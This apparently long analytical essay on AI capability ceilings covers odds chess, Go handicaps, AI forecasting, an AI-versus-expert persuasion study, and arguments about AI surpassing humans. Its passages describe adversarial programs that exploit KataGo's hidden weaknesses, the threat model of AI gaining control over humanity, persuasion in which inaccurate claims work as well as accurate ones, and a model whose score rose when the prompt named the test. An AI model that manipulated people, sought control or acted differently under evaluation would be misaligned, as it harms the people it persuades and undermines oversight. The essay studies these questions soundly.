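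Caruana was ranked second in the world when he scored half a point in nine blitz games. Benjamin, rated 2473, narrowly won his match, most likely because he had an hour for each game. However, the match had only eight games, and it would have been tied if Leela had won one of the five draws. With very little time, people can lose even with an extra queen. Kaufman counted 338 wins for Leela, 50 draws and 58 losses at queen odds against strong online players who had one minute for the whole game.

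Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates how much thinking time matters. In November 2025, Leela started without one rook against 17 players rated from about 1900 to 2463, who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. They played for prize money in a chess club, where cheating was difficult. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which is about what a player rated 2321 would score against opponents averaging 2166, as these did. In blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela performed at 2909. By this measure, the extra time was worth nearly 600 points to the human players.

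Leela used little time in any of these games. In the Benjamin match it examined 20,000 positions per move, which took about a second. Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. The operators then raised the limit to 30,000, and Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew four. Kaufman admits that the improvement could be a coincidence, but the result leaves open how well an odds program would do with more computing power.

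### How an engine makes up for a missing rook

A normal engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. That is a bad assumption when it is a rook down, because the game is already lost against best play. The odds versions of Leela therefore avoid exchanging pieces. Kaufman explains that a side with 8 units of material against 9 is better off than one with 4 against 5, whoever the opponent is. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler thinks that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best moves. He adds that the side that is behind must often accept an even worse position to get winning chances.

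The Jerusalem games fit this description. Lichess uses Stockfish to rate the accuracy of each player's moves, and everyone who won at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%. Some of the losers reached 90–92%. They rarely made obvious blunders, but the positions stayed so complicated that they eventually overlooked something. In the five human wins, the players found ways to simplify into endings where the extra material was decisive.

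A stronger player can also fail to win because the position leaves no way to use greater skill. In the thread about Nakamura, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, who has a Lichess rating of 2082, reports that he lost nine and drew five of his 14 blitz games against Leela at rook odds. Nakamura had the same number of draws. In several of his games, Restrepo locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth until the game was drawn by repetition. Leela could have given up material to open the position, but at some risk of losing. Deeper analysis of a completely blocked board would have gained nothing, so this is a small task ceiling inside a game that otherwise has plenty of headroom.

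### What the handicap measures

The largest handicap a player can give and still break even shows how much material better play can replace, which a win rate in ordinary games does not. The Leela Chess Zero project used the Jerusalem results and earlier games to estimate how highly rated a human must be to play Leela evenly in a slow game. The estimate is about 2600 if Leela starts without a knight, 2400 without a rook, and perhaps 2000 without both knights. If the 2600 estimate is right, Carlsen, who is rated 2804 and would almost certainly lose on equal terms, could expect to score 76% in slow games with an extra knight.

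These are rough estimates by people who run the program, and the one for knight odds is based on few slow games. The Elo formula also fits odds games badly. An ordinary player's performance rating should be about the same whoever the opponents are, but Leela's in Jerusalem was 2321 against the whole field and 2417 against the titled players, because it accepted early draws that weaker opponents were glad to take.

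Material is no better than Elo as an interval scale. Beginners learn that a knight is worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The Leela team values a knight handicap at the start of the game at 3, a rook at about 4 and a queen at 8, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. By these values, a rook is a smaller handicap than beginners are taught, which may be why Nakamura expected to do better with the extra rook than he did.

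By the same values, playing without a queen against an opponent without one knight is a larger handicap than playing without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for the first titled player to come out ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games with this handicap. Grandmasters and titled players at or near international master level (the rank below grandmaster) played more than 400 games with three minutes plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, scoring 20–14 overall after a losing first day. The next best score was 25–32. Players could keep trying, so his result is partly the best of many attempts. The organisers also expect Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute the opponent has.

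People who predicted the limits of such handicaps have so far set them too low. Kaufman, in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, recalls that about ten years earlier most people on a computer chess forum thought it would always be impossible for an engine to win a rapid match at knight odds against any human in the world. By the end of 2025, the Leela team had reported large wins over grandmasters in rapid games at rook odds. Leela has not played such a match against Carlsen, so the original claim is still untested in its strict form. According to Blass (2025), members of the team now believe that Leela will one day beat the best players at rook odds even in slow games, though it could not do so yet. There must be a limit, because a player with only a king left cannot win, however skilled.

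### Go: handicap stones and hidden weaknesses

Go players have used handicaps for centuries. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory, and a weaker player may place extra stones before the game begins. In January 2018 the Chinese program FineArt gave Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, a two-stone handicap and won. In December 2019 Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo three years earlier, received a two-stone handicap in two games against the Korean program HanDol and won one of them. Strong players commonly estimate that top professionals need two or three extra stones for an even game against the best programs.

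Before programs overtook them, Go professionals commonly guessed that they would need a handicap of three or four stones against a perfect player. If they were right, today's programs would be close to perfect. But nobody could test the guess, and chess players were also confident about the handicap they would need.

Draws hide fewer differences in skill in Go than in chess. White usually receives 6½ or 7½ extra points for moving second, and the half point prevents draws. A slightly better program can therefore win most of its games by a tiny margin, and its rating will reflect those wins. Ratings reach a ceiling only near perfect play, because the same colour would win every game between two perfect players, and each would score 50% if they alternated colours.

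Both ratings and handicap stones measure how a program does against opponents who play normal Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo, at settings that made it stronger than any human, by steering the game into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. Amateurs could easily beat the same programs. A strong human amateur later learned the method and won with it, without a computer's help during the games.

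So a program that can give a world champion two stones may lose an even game to an amateur who knows its weakness. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateur. KataGo's average result is also a very poor guide to its worst, since the weakness hardly mattered in millions of ordinary games and it took a deliberate search to find it. Patient opponents have had some similar success in chess by looking for opening lines in which the knight-odds version of Leela goes wrong.

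In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness: training on positions from the known attacks, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program, despite the program's high average strength. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old idea.

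### From the board to other contests

Handicap games are one of the few ways to measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. With enough time to think, a strong grandmaster with an extra knight can compete with a program he would otherwise never beat. With an extra queen, players near international master level already break even in blitz. These results seem to offer some comfort to people who worry about AI systems much cleverer than themselves, because by analogy, people with a large enough lead in money, equipment or numbers could defeat an opponent that plans far better.

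The usual reply is that the world offers more options than a board. A chess player who is a rook down can't add a piece, move twice in a row or win over the opponent's pieces, but someone who is losing in business, politics or war can look for allies, invent something, or wait until the other side stops paying attention. The chess results partly support this, since Leela overcame the largest material deficits when positions were complicated and opponents had little time, and people won by simplifying the position. Real conflicts are more complicated than chess and often leave little time to think.

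But the side with the lead has more options too. The rules of these matches forbade the grandmasters to consult an engine or each other. A government or a company can ask thousands of people for advice, use its own computers, and refuse to deal with an opponent it doesn't trust. Which side gains more from the extra freedom depends on the conflict, and we can't determine it from chess games.

Other differences affect the comparison in both directions. Chess and Go have fixed rules, and both players see the whole board, so in principle a player could work out the best move by thought alone. A doctor or a general often lacks facts that no amount of thinking can supply, which limits what extra ability can do. Players also take turns and normally start with equal forces, while in other contests one side may act a hundred times as fast or command far more computers. The best possible result in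 a game is a win, or a draw against a perfect opponent, whereas a company can usually earn more than it did last year and a new drug may cure people whom no earlier drug could help. Such work has a ceiling too, but nobody has an equivalent of Schaeffer's proof to show where it is.

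## Forecasting and persuasion: how much room there is above the best people

The limits on forecasting and persuasion come from the world and the audience rather than from a rulebook. Some events depend on details that nobody can measure in time, and people will change their minds only so far. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people and persuade better than human experts in text conversations, so how much more they can improve depends on where these limits are.

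### The Brier score and its floor

Forecasters usually state a probability, and the Brier score measures how far it was from what happened. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 60% chance scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it rains and 0.6² = 0.36 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's result is the average over many events. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

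If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Even a perfect forecaster cannot expect a score below q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is the penalty for being wrong about the chance. If the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and one who says 60% expects 0.22. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% expects 0.25, which is only 0.04 worse than the perfect forecaster.

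Luck easily hides such small gaps. Over 50 events of this kind, the perfect forecaster would have about a 22% chance of scoring worse than the one who always says 60%. The expected gap between them would reach twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error) only after about 340 events.

A small difference in score can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a contract on a prediction market costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if a certain event happens. A trader who knows the true chance is 70%, and bets a quarter of her current money on each of 100 such contracts in turn, will typically end up with almost nine times what she started with. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the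 sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so he was probably lucky as well as skilled.

### Chaos and the weather

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that unlimited intelligence would not bring unlimited foresight. Their essay introduces an investigation by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They imagine a system with any amount of thinking power, bound only by the laws of physics. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that a mind which knew every force and position at one instant could calculate the entire future. Heninger and Johnson reply that such a mind would need perfect measurements, and that in many systems nearly perfect ones are not good enough.

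These systems are chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. In 20 days they grow by a factor of 1,024, so measurements a thousand times more precise would extend useful forecasts by about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. Extending the forecast by a year would take measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise, and quantum physics limits how precise measurements can be.

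Greater precision extends forecasts less in the real atmosphere than in this example. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so each improvement in precision adds less time than the one before. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when historical averages for the location do better. Hindustan Times says forecasts become random at about 15 days.

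AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the European weather centre's leading physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. GenCast, a 2024 model that predicts a range of possible outcomes, beat the centre's equivalent system on 97% of 1,320 measures up to 15 days ahead, so both models improved accuracy while forecasting roughly as far ahead as the existing systems.

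It is less clear whether AI can make useful forecasts further ahead. In 2025 the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting data for GraphCast and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. But they chose the adjustments by looking at the weather that followed, which no real forecaster can do. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own errors. The experiment gives some reason to think the two-week limit is too pessimistic, but it does not give forecasters a way to exceed that limit.

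Heninger and Johnson point out, however, that the statistics of a chaotic system can stay predictable even when its exact course does not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day in June ten years from now, but the usual number of rainy days in June is easy to estimate. Such statistical prediction fails if the statistics change unpredictably, or if the system can settle into several patterns depending on how it starts. Even then, a very capable AI system might find regularities that people have missed.

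Heninger and Johnson also investigated the human brain, where single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody knows how much this affects a whole person's behaviour, but they think some important aspects of behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over someone.

### Acting without long forecasts

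A limit on prediction does not necessarily limit what a planner can achieve, because planners can often choose which questions their plans depend on. A farmer who cannot predict next summer's rain can plant a crop that tolerates both drought and flood, and a trader can restrict her bets to events she understands better than the market does.

Reacting faster also reduces the need for foresight. If errors double every two days, they grow to 32 times their original size over a ten-day plan, but to only 1.4 times for someone who measures again and revises the plan every day.

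Some outcomes are easier to bring about than to predict. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, but a person can keep it upright by moving a hand. Chaos can even help, because small pushes grow just as small errors do. But choosing the right push requires knowing what it will do, which nobody can know beyond the forecast horizon.

These replies are convincing for processes that people can observe often and influence easily. They help less if the decisive action comes only once, or if other people are trying to steer the same events in another direction. Steering also requires conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that about a year before it was written, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary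 ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

### AI against the public, professionals and superforecasters

Skilled forecasters can predict political and economic events further ahead. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the best human forecasters, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore far from the limit of how far ahead such events can be predicted.

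ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with both groups. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark includes only questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the rest from databases of things like share prices. AI passed the general public first. The public's median forecast had fallen from 2nd place on the leaderboard to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

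In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several language models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

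ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions and converts them to an index,

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50, and one who is certain and correct about every outcome gets 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, gives the following scores on market questions in August 2026. The last column converts them back.

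| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the market price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Anyone who copied the market price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Much of the accuracy comes from the market price, which the superforecasters also saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

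The human results are also old and few. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. Cassi answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

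The human baseline is hard to beat because it is the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. A reader made this point in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cassi's system also combines several forecasts, so it has a similar advantage.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions at the same time. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 41% if the professionals gave it 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's results.

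| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap between the teams. Because that interval includes zero, the comparison could not establish which team was better. The summer gap was even smaller. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

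In the same summer, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants. No AI had won it before. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, laertes, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) reports that the British company Mantic came second, ahead of every human.

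The Cup and the professional comparison do not contradict each other, because anyone can enter the Cup and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. A season also has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck strongly affects who comes first. For example, Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election when the consensus was roughly 30%. He won, so Mantic got the better Brier score, 0.36 against the consensus's 0.49. But if his true chance was 30%, the consensus forecast was better but unlucky. Luck is a less likely explanation for three AI systems finishing in the top five.

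None of these contests included forecasts several years ahead. A forecaster at Mantic thinks people still have an advantage at that range, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

### How much better forecasts could get

Cassi's Brier score on market questions is 0.055, and it could improve by that full amount only if every outcome were knowable in advance. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so Cassi has already covered 78% of the distance from there to zero. Some unknown part of the remaining 0.055 is due to chance, and no forecaster could remove it. If every event had a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who knew this would still score only 54 on the index, so the gap between 76.6 and 100 does not measure how much room is left for improvement.

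The best systems still seem to have room to improve. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says that AI agents cannot open some web pages that people can read, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes make mistakes with probabilities. The first problem should be easy to fix. He also says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and that people often use judgement only because a full analysis would take too long.

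If forecasting systems built in different ways all stopped improving at about the same score, that would be some evidence of a floor, but not proof, because they might all lack the same information. The bots do not appear to have stopped improving, since they went from far behind the professionals to nearly level with them in about a year. The next few years should provide better evidence, because until now the systems have been catching up with people.

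### Persuasion against experts

Unpredictable brains would not protect people from ordinary persuasion, because a persuader does not need to predict each listener's reaction if the same arguments work on enough of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI persuades people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants.

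In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers used several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and instructed them to persuade by providing information.

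The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champions. The researchers held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics that everyone argued about, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

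| Persuaders | People | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a separate experiment, so the bottom row does not add up to the same total as the others. In that experiment, debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

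Limiting the AI worked much better. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.7 to +1.6 points for the difference. This handicap removed the AI's lead, whereas a chess engine can keep its lead even after giving its opponent an extra knight. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information.

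The best individual persuader had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted a normal curve to each group of persuaders and estimated the share of new persuaders from that group who would beat the AI. The highest estimate was 0.09%, for the tournament's best workers. If that rate held for the most persuasive tenth of Britain's roughly 55 million adults, about 5,000 people would beat the AI. The far tail of a fitted curve cannot show whether these people exist, but the study does not establish that AI is more persuasive than every living person.

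The fourth experiment tested behaviour instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or to an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the unrelated conversations, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The sums were small, and because donations were capped at £1, the experiment could not distinguish someone Claude had persuaded to give £10 from someone willing to give £1.

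### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

More information brought diminishing returns in these experiments, but the effect did not plateau. The average effect of each group of persuaders rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims they made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and their effects differed by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims.

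If this continued, a further 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual density, these would fill nearly 6,000 words, or about 25 minutes of reading. The whole conversation now lasts 14 minutes, so the reader would probably run out of time before the AI ran out of arguments. A better persuader might choose stronger claims instead of adding more, but the experiments did not test how far that could go. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones.

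The main results do not show whether larger models persuade better. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most effective model, but the models differed in many ways besides size, and most of the developers do not publish the models' sizes.

The results also do not show the effect of longer conversations. Participants chose how long to talk, from two exchanges to a limit of ten. Those who kept talking may have been more interested or more open to persuasion from the start, so comparing short conversations with long ones would not isolate the effect of length.

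The rating scale also has a ceiling. The AI's lead over people was 3.7 points among participants who already tended to agree with the proposal, compared with 8.7 among those who tended to disagree. Hackenburg and colleagues say that part of this difference may arise because participants who already agreed had less room to move up the scale. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people. About half of the opponents therefore still did not support it after 14 minutes with the AI, the best persuader in the study.

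Most of the effect had also worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The effect of one conversation may be limited mainly by how much people remember, in which case regular conversations could achieve much more. Or people may return to their old views each time, because their friends, their interests and the news have not changed.

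The study cannot distinguish a ceiling on persuasion from the limits of a short experiment. To separate them, researchers could randomly assign people to have one conversation or twenty, with a weaker or stronger model, and measure their opinions a year later. If opinions levelled off at the same point whichever model people talked to, the limit would come from the audience. If the stronger models kept moving people further, the ceiling would be higher than any effect measured in these experiments.

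## Chimpanzees, ordinary people and Einstein: arguing from one gap in ability to another

No experiment can yet show how far AI will surpass people, so writers argue from gaps between existing minds. One common argument is that AI may one day be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. Another is that an ordinary person and Albert Einstein are very close together on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, so AI will move quickly from the ordinary person's level to Einstein's. The first argument is mainly about how far AI could surpass people, and the second about how soon.

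### The chimpanzee argument

The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* presents the argument that humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and that they control the future of life on Earth, including the future of chimpanzees. By this argument, an AI system smarter than humans by a similar margin might gain similar control over them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a fuller version of this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that explains why they can reach the moon. Apart from some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, the main difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Human brains grew gradually over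 evolutionary time, but the two species developed a huge gap in ability quickly by the standards of evolution.

Yudkowsky and Soares see this as evidence of a threshold effect, in which a small change in a cause produces a very large change in the result. Their example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.99 new ones, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after 1,000 rounds. With an average of 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion.

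Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which change in the brain mattered, or how close AI is to a similar threshold. Reaching one might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research. Size alone is a poor guide, because parameter counts grew about 1,200-fold in four years, from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate. They accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

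### The Einstein argument

Yudkowsky made the second argument in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from May 2008. He writes that in everyday life people picture a scale of intelligence that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. Distance on this line represents difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and may differ only by a few minor genetic "engine tweaks". Both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee.

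Yudkowsky's factual evidence for so much room to the right of Einstein is that brains are badly suited to much of what people now do with them. For example, a person whose brain has trillions of connections needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. The drawing is not evidence for that room, and Yudkowsky admits that his own picture of the region came from science fiction.

A forecast based on distance in design also assumes that the work of building a mind grows with that distance. Scott Alexander described what would follow in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030, many people would expect it to reach an ordinary person's level in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it might reach an ordinary person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

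### Decades between beginner and champion

Researchers at AI Impacts (2020) checked this against history by measuring how long programs took to cross the human range in several tasks. The table combines their figure for chess with those from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* and similar reports on StarCraft, a computer strategy game, and ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

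| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 50 years |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner to superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | untrained to trained person | 3 years |

These times depend on where one starts counting. On ImageNet, programs had already taken more than 14 years to match an untrained person. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts reports that programs took only two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level at the quiz show Jeopardy to beating the best player, but this period excludes the earlier progress from beginner to champion level.

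The time AI takes to cross the range of human ability is the width of that range divided by the speed of progress, so a short crossing time does not prove that the range is narrow. Chess programs rose from a rating of about 1300 to 2800 in roughly forty years, or 38 points a year. At ten times that pace, they would have covered the same distance in four years. A single program can also cross the range much faster than the field did. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself, but only after researchers had spent decades working out how to build it.

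### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander found the Einstein argument convincing until he saw AI Impacts' earlier data on chess and Go, and he considers several ways to reconcile the two. One is that the brain evolved for other purposes and plays chess very inefficiently. He compares it to a powerful gaming computer that is locked to run only Minecraft, so a girl who wants a calculator has to build one from the game's blocks. Some people may be much better than others at using the brain's full power for chess, so a small difference between brains could produce a large difference in play. But he points out that driving uses abilities the brain did evolve for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

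Another possibility is that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and the average happens to fall within the human range. Alexander thinks this does happen but is surprised that the average falls there so often. A reader replied that people only compare themselves with computers at tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like adding up spreadsheets.

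He also considers the possibility that the human range really is immense. On an imaginary scale for all animals, mice might score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If it took five years to build a program at the chimpanzee's level, steady progress would take another 45 to reach Einstein's. A range that wide would be bad news in a different way, because evolution would have raised intelligence enormously in a short time. That suggests intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists.

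Measurements of people do not settle how wide the range of human ability is. The psychologist David Wechsler concluded in 1935 that in simple capacities, such as running, the best of a thousand people are often only two or three times as good as the worst. AI Impacts mentions much larger ratios for complicated work. In one study from 1957, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Both findings can be true, because small differences in several abilities can multiply. If a scientist's output is the product of three independent abilities, and the best person is 2.5 times as good as the worst at each, someone best at all three produces almost 16 times as much (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5) as someone worst at all three.

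### Broken rocket cars

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues against inferring rapid AI progress from the similarity of human brains. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. A slow car may only have a broken fuel tank, which can be fixed in an afternoon because someone has already designed a fast car. Someone building a car from scratch still has to do all of that design work, so matching the slowest car in the yard does not mean they will soon match the fastest.

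Harmful mutations could play the part of the broken fuel tank. Suppose that each person is born with an average of one new mutation that slightly impairs the brain, and that natural selection removes 1% of all such mutations in each generation. Their number stops growing when as many disappear as arise, which happens at

1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 mutations per person.

The number of harmful mutations people carry varies by chance, with an average of about 100 and an SD of about 10. Someone with only 70 would be 3 SD better off than average without having any improvement that other people lack. The calculation uses only the mutation rate and the strength of selection, so people would vary in this way whether better brains were easy or hard to design.

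Grace does not claim to know how much of the variation in intelligence comes from such mutations. She argues that similar brains with very different abilities would be unsurprising either way, and so are weak evidence about how fast AI will improve. Alexander objects that this does not settle whether the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person is much larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He is right, but the Einstein argument assumes both that the second gap is small and that a small gap takes little work to cross.

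A reader asked Grace whether AI systems might also be broken versions of a good design, and so improve quickly. She replied that this would be strange, since the best systems are by definition the best anyone has built. There have since been some small examples of this in language models, such as Claude 3.5, whose creativity score jumped when the prompt merely named the test.

### Faster crossings since 2024

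In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed, in reply to a critic, that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He added that the distance was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year development, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He later confirmed that his mistake was about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other. Some of his readers had always taken the diagram to be about how far intelligence could go beyond Einstein's, and recent progress has no bearing on that claim.

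The latest crossings are much shorter than those in the table. In forecasting, AI systems went from behind the general public in 2024 to level with the superforecasters in July 2026. In mathematics, language models went from weak reasoning in 2024 to full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. Both crossings took about two years, far less than the decades that chess and Go took but far more than a day.

Developers now spend far more on each model than anyone spent on a chess program, which would shorten the time needed to cross the human range even if that range were as wide as ever. A language model also brings general knowledge to each new task, whereas the builders of chess programs started almost from nothing. The measured time again depends on the starting point. Programs have been proving theorems since the 1950s, and counting from then gives about seventy years for mathematics.

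Training on human writing may also have changed where AI progress is fast and where it is slow. Within months, it takes a model from random output to something like the ability of the people who wrote the text. Going further requires data that few people could have written, or other methods such as practice on problems with checkable answers. So progress might be slow within the human range because of how developers train language models, even if the gap between ordinary and exceptional minds is small. A different kind of AI could cross that range at a different speed.

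### Apes and two-year-olds

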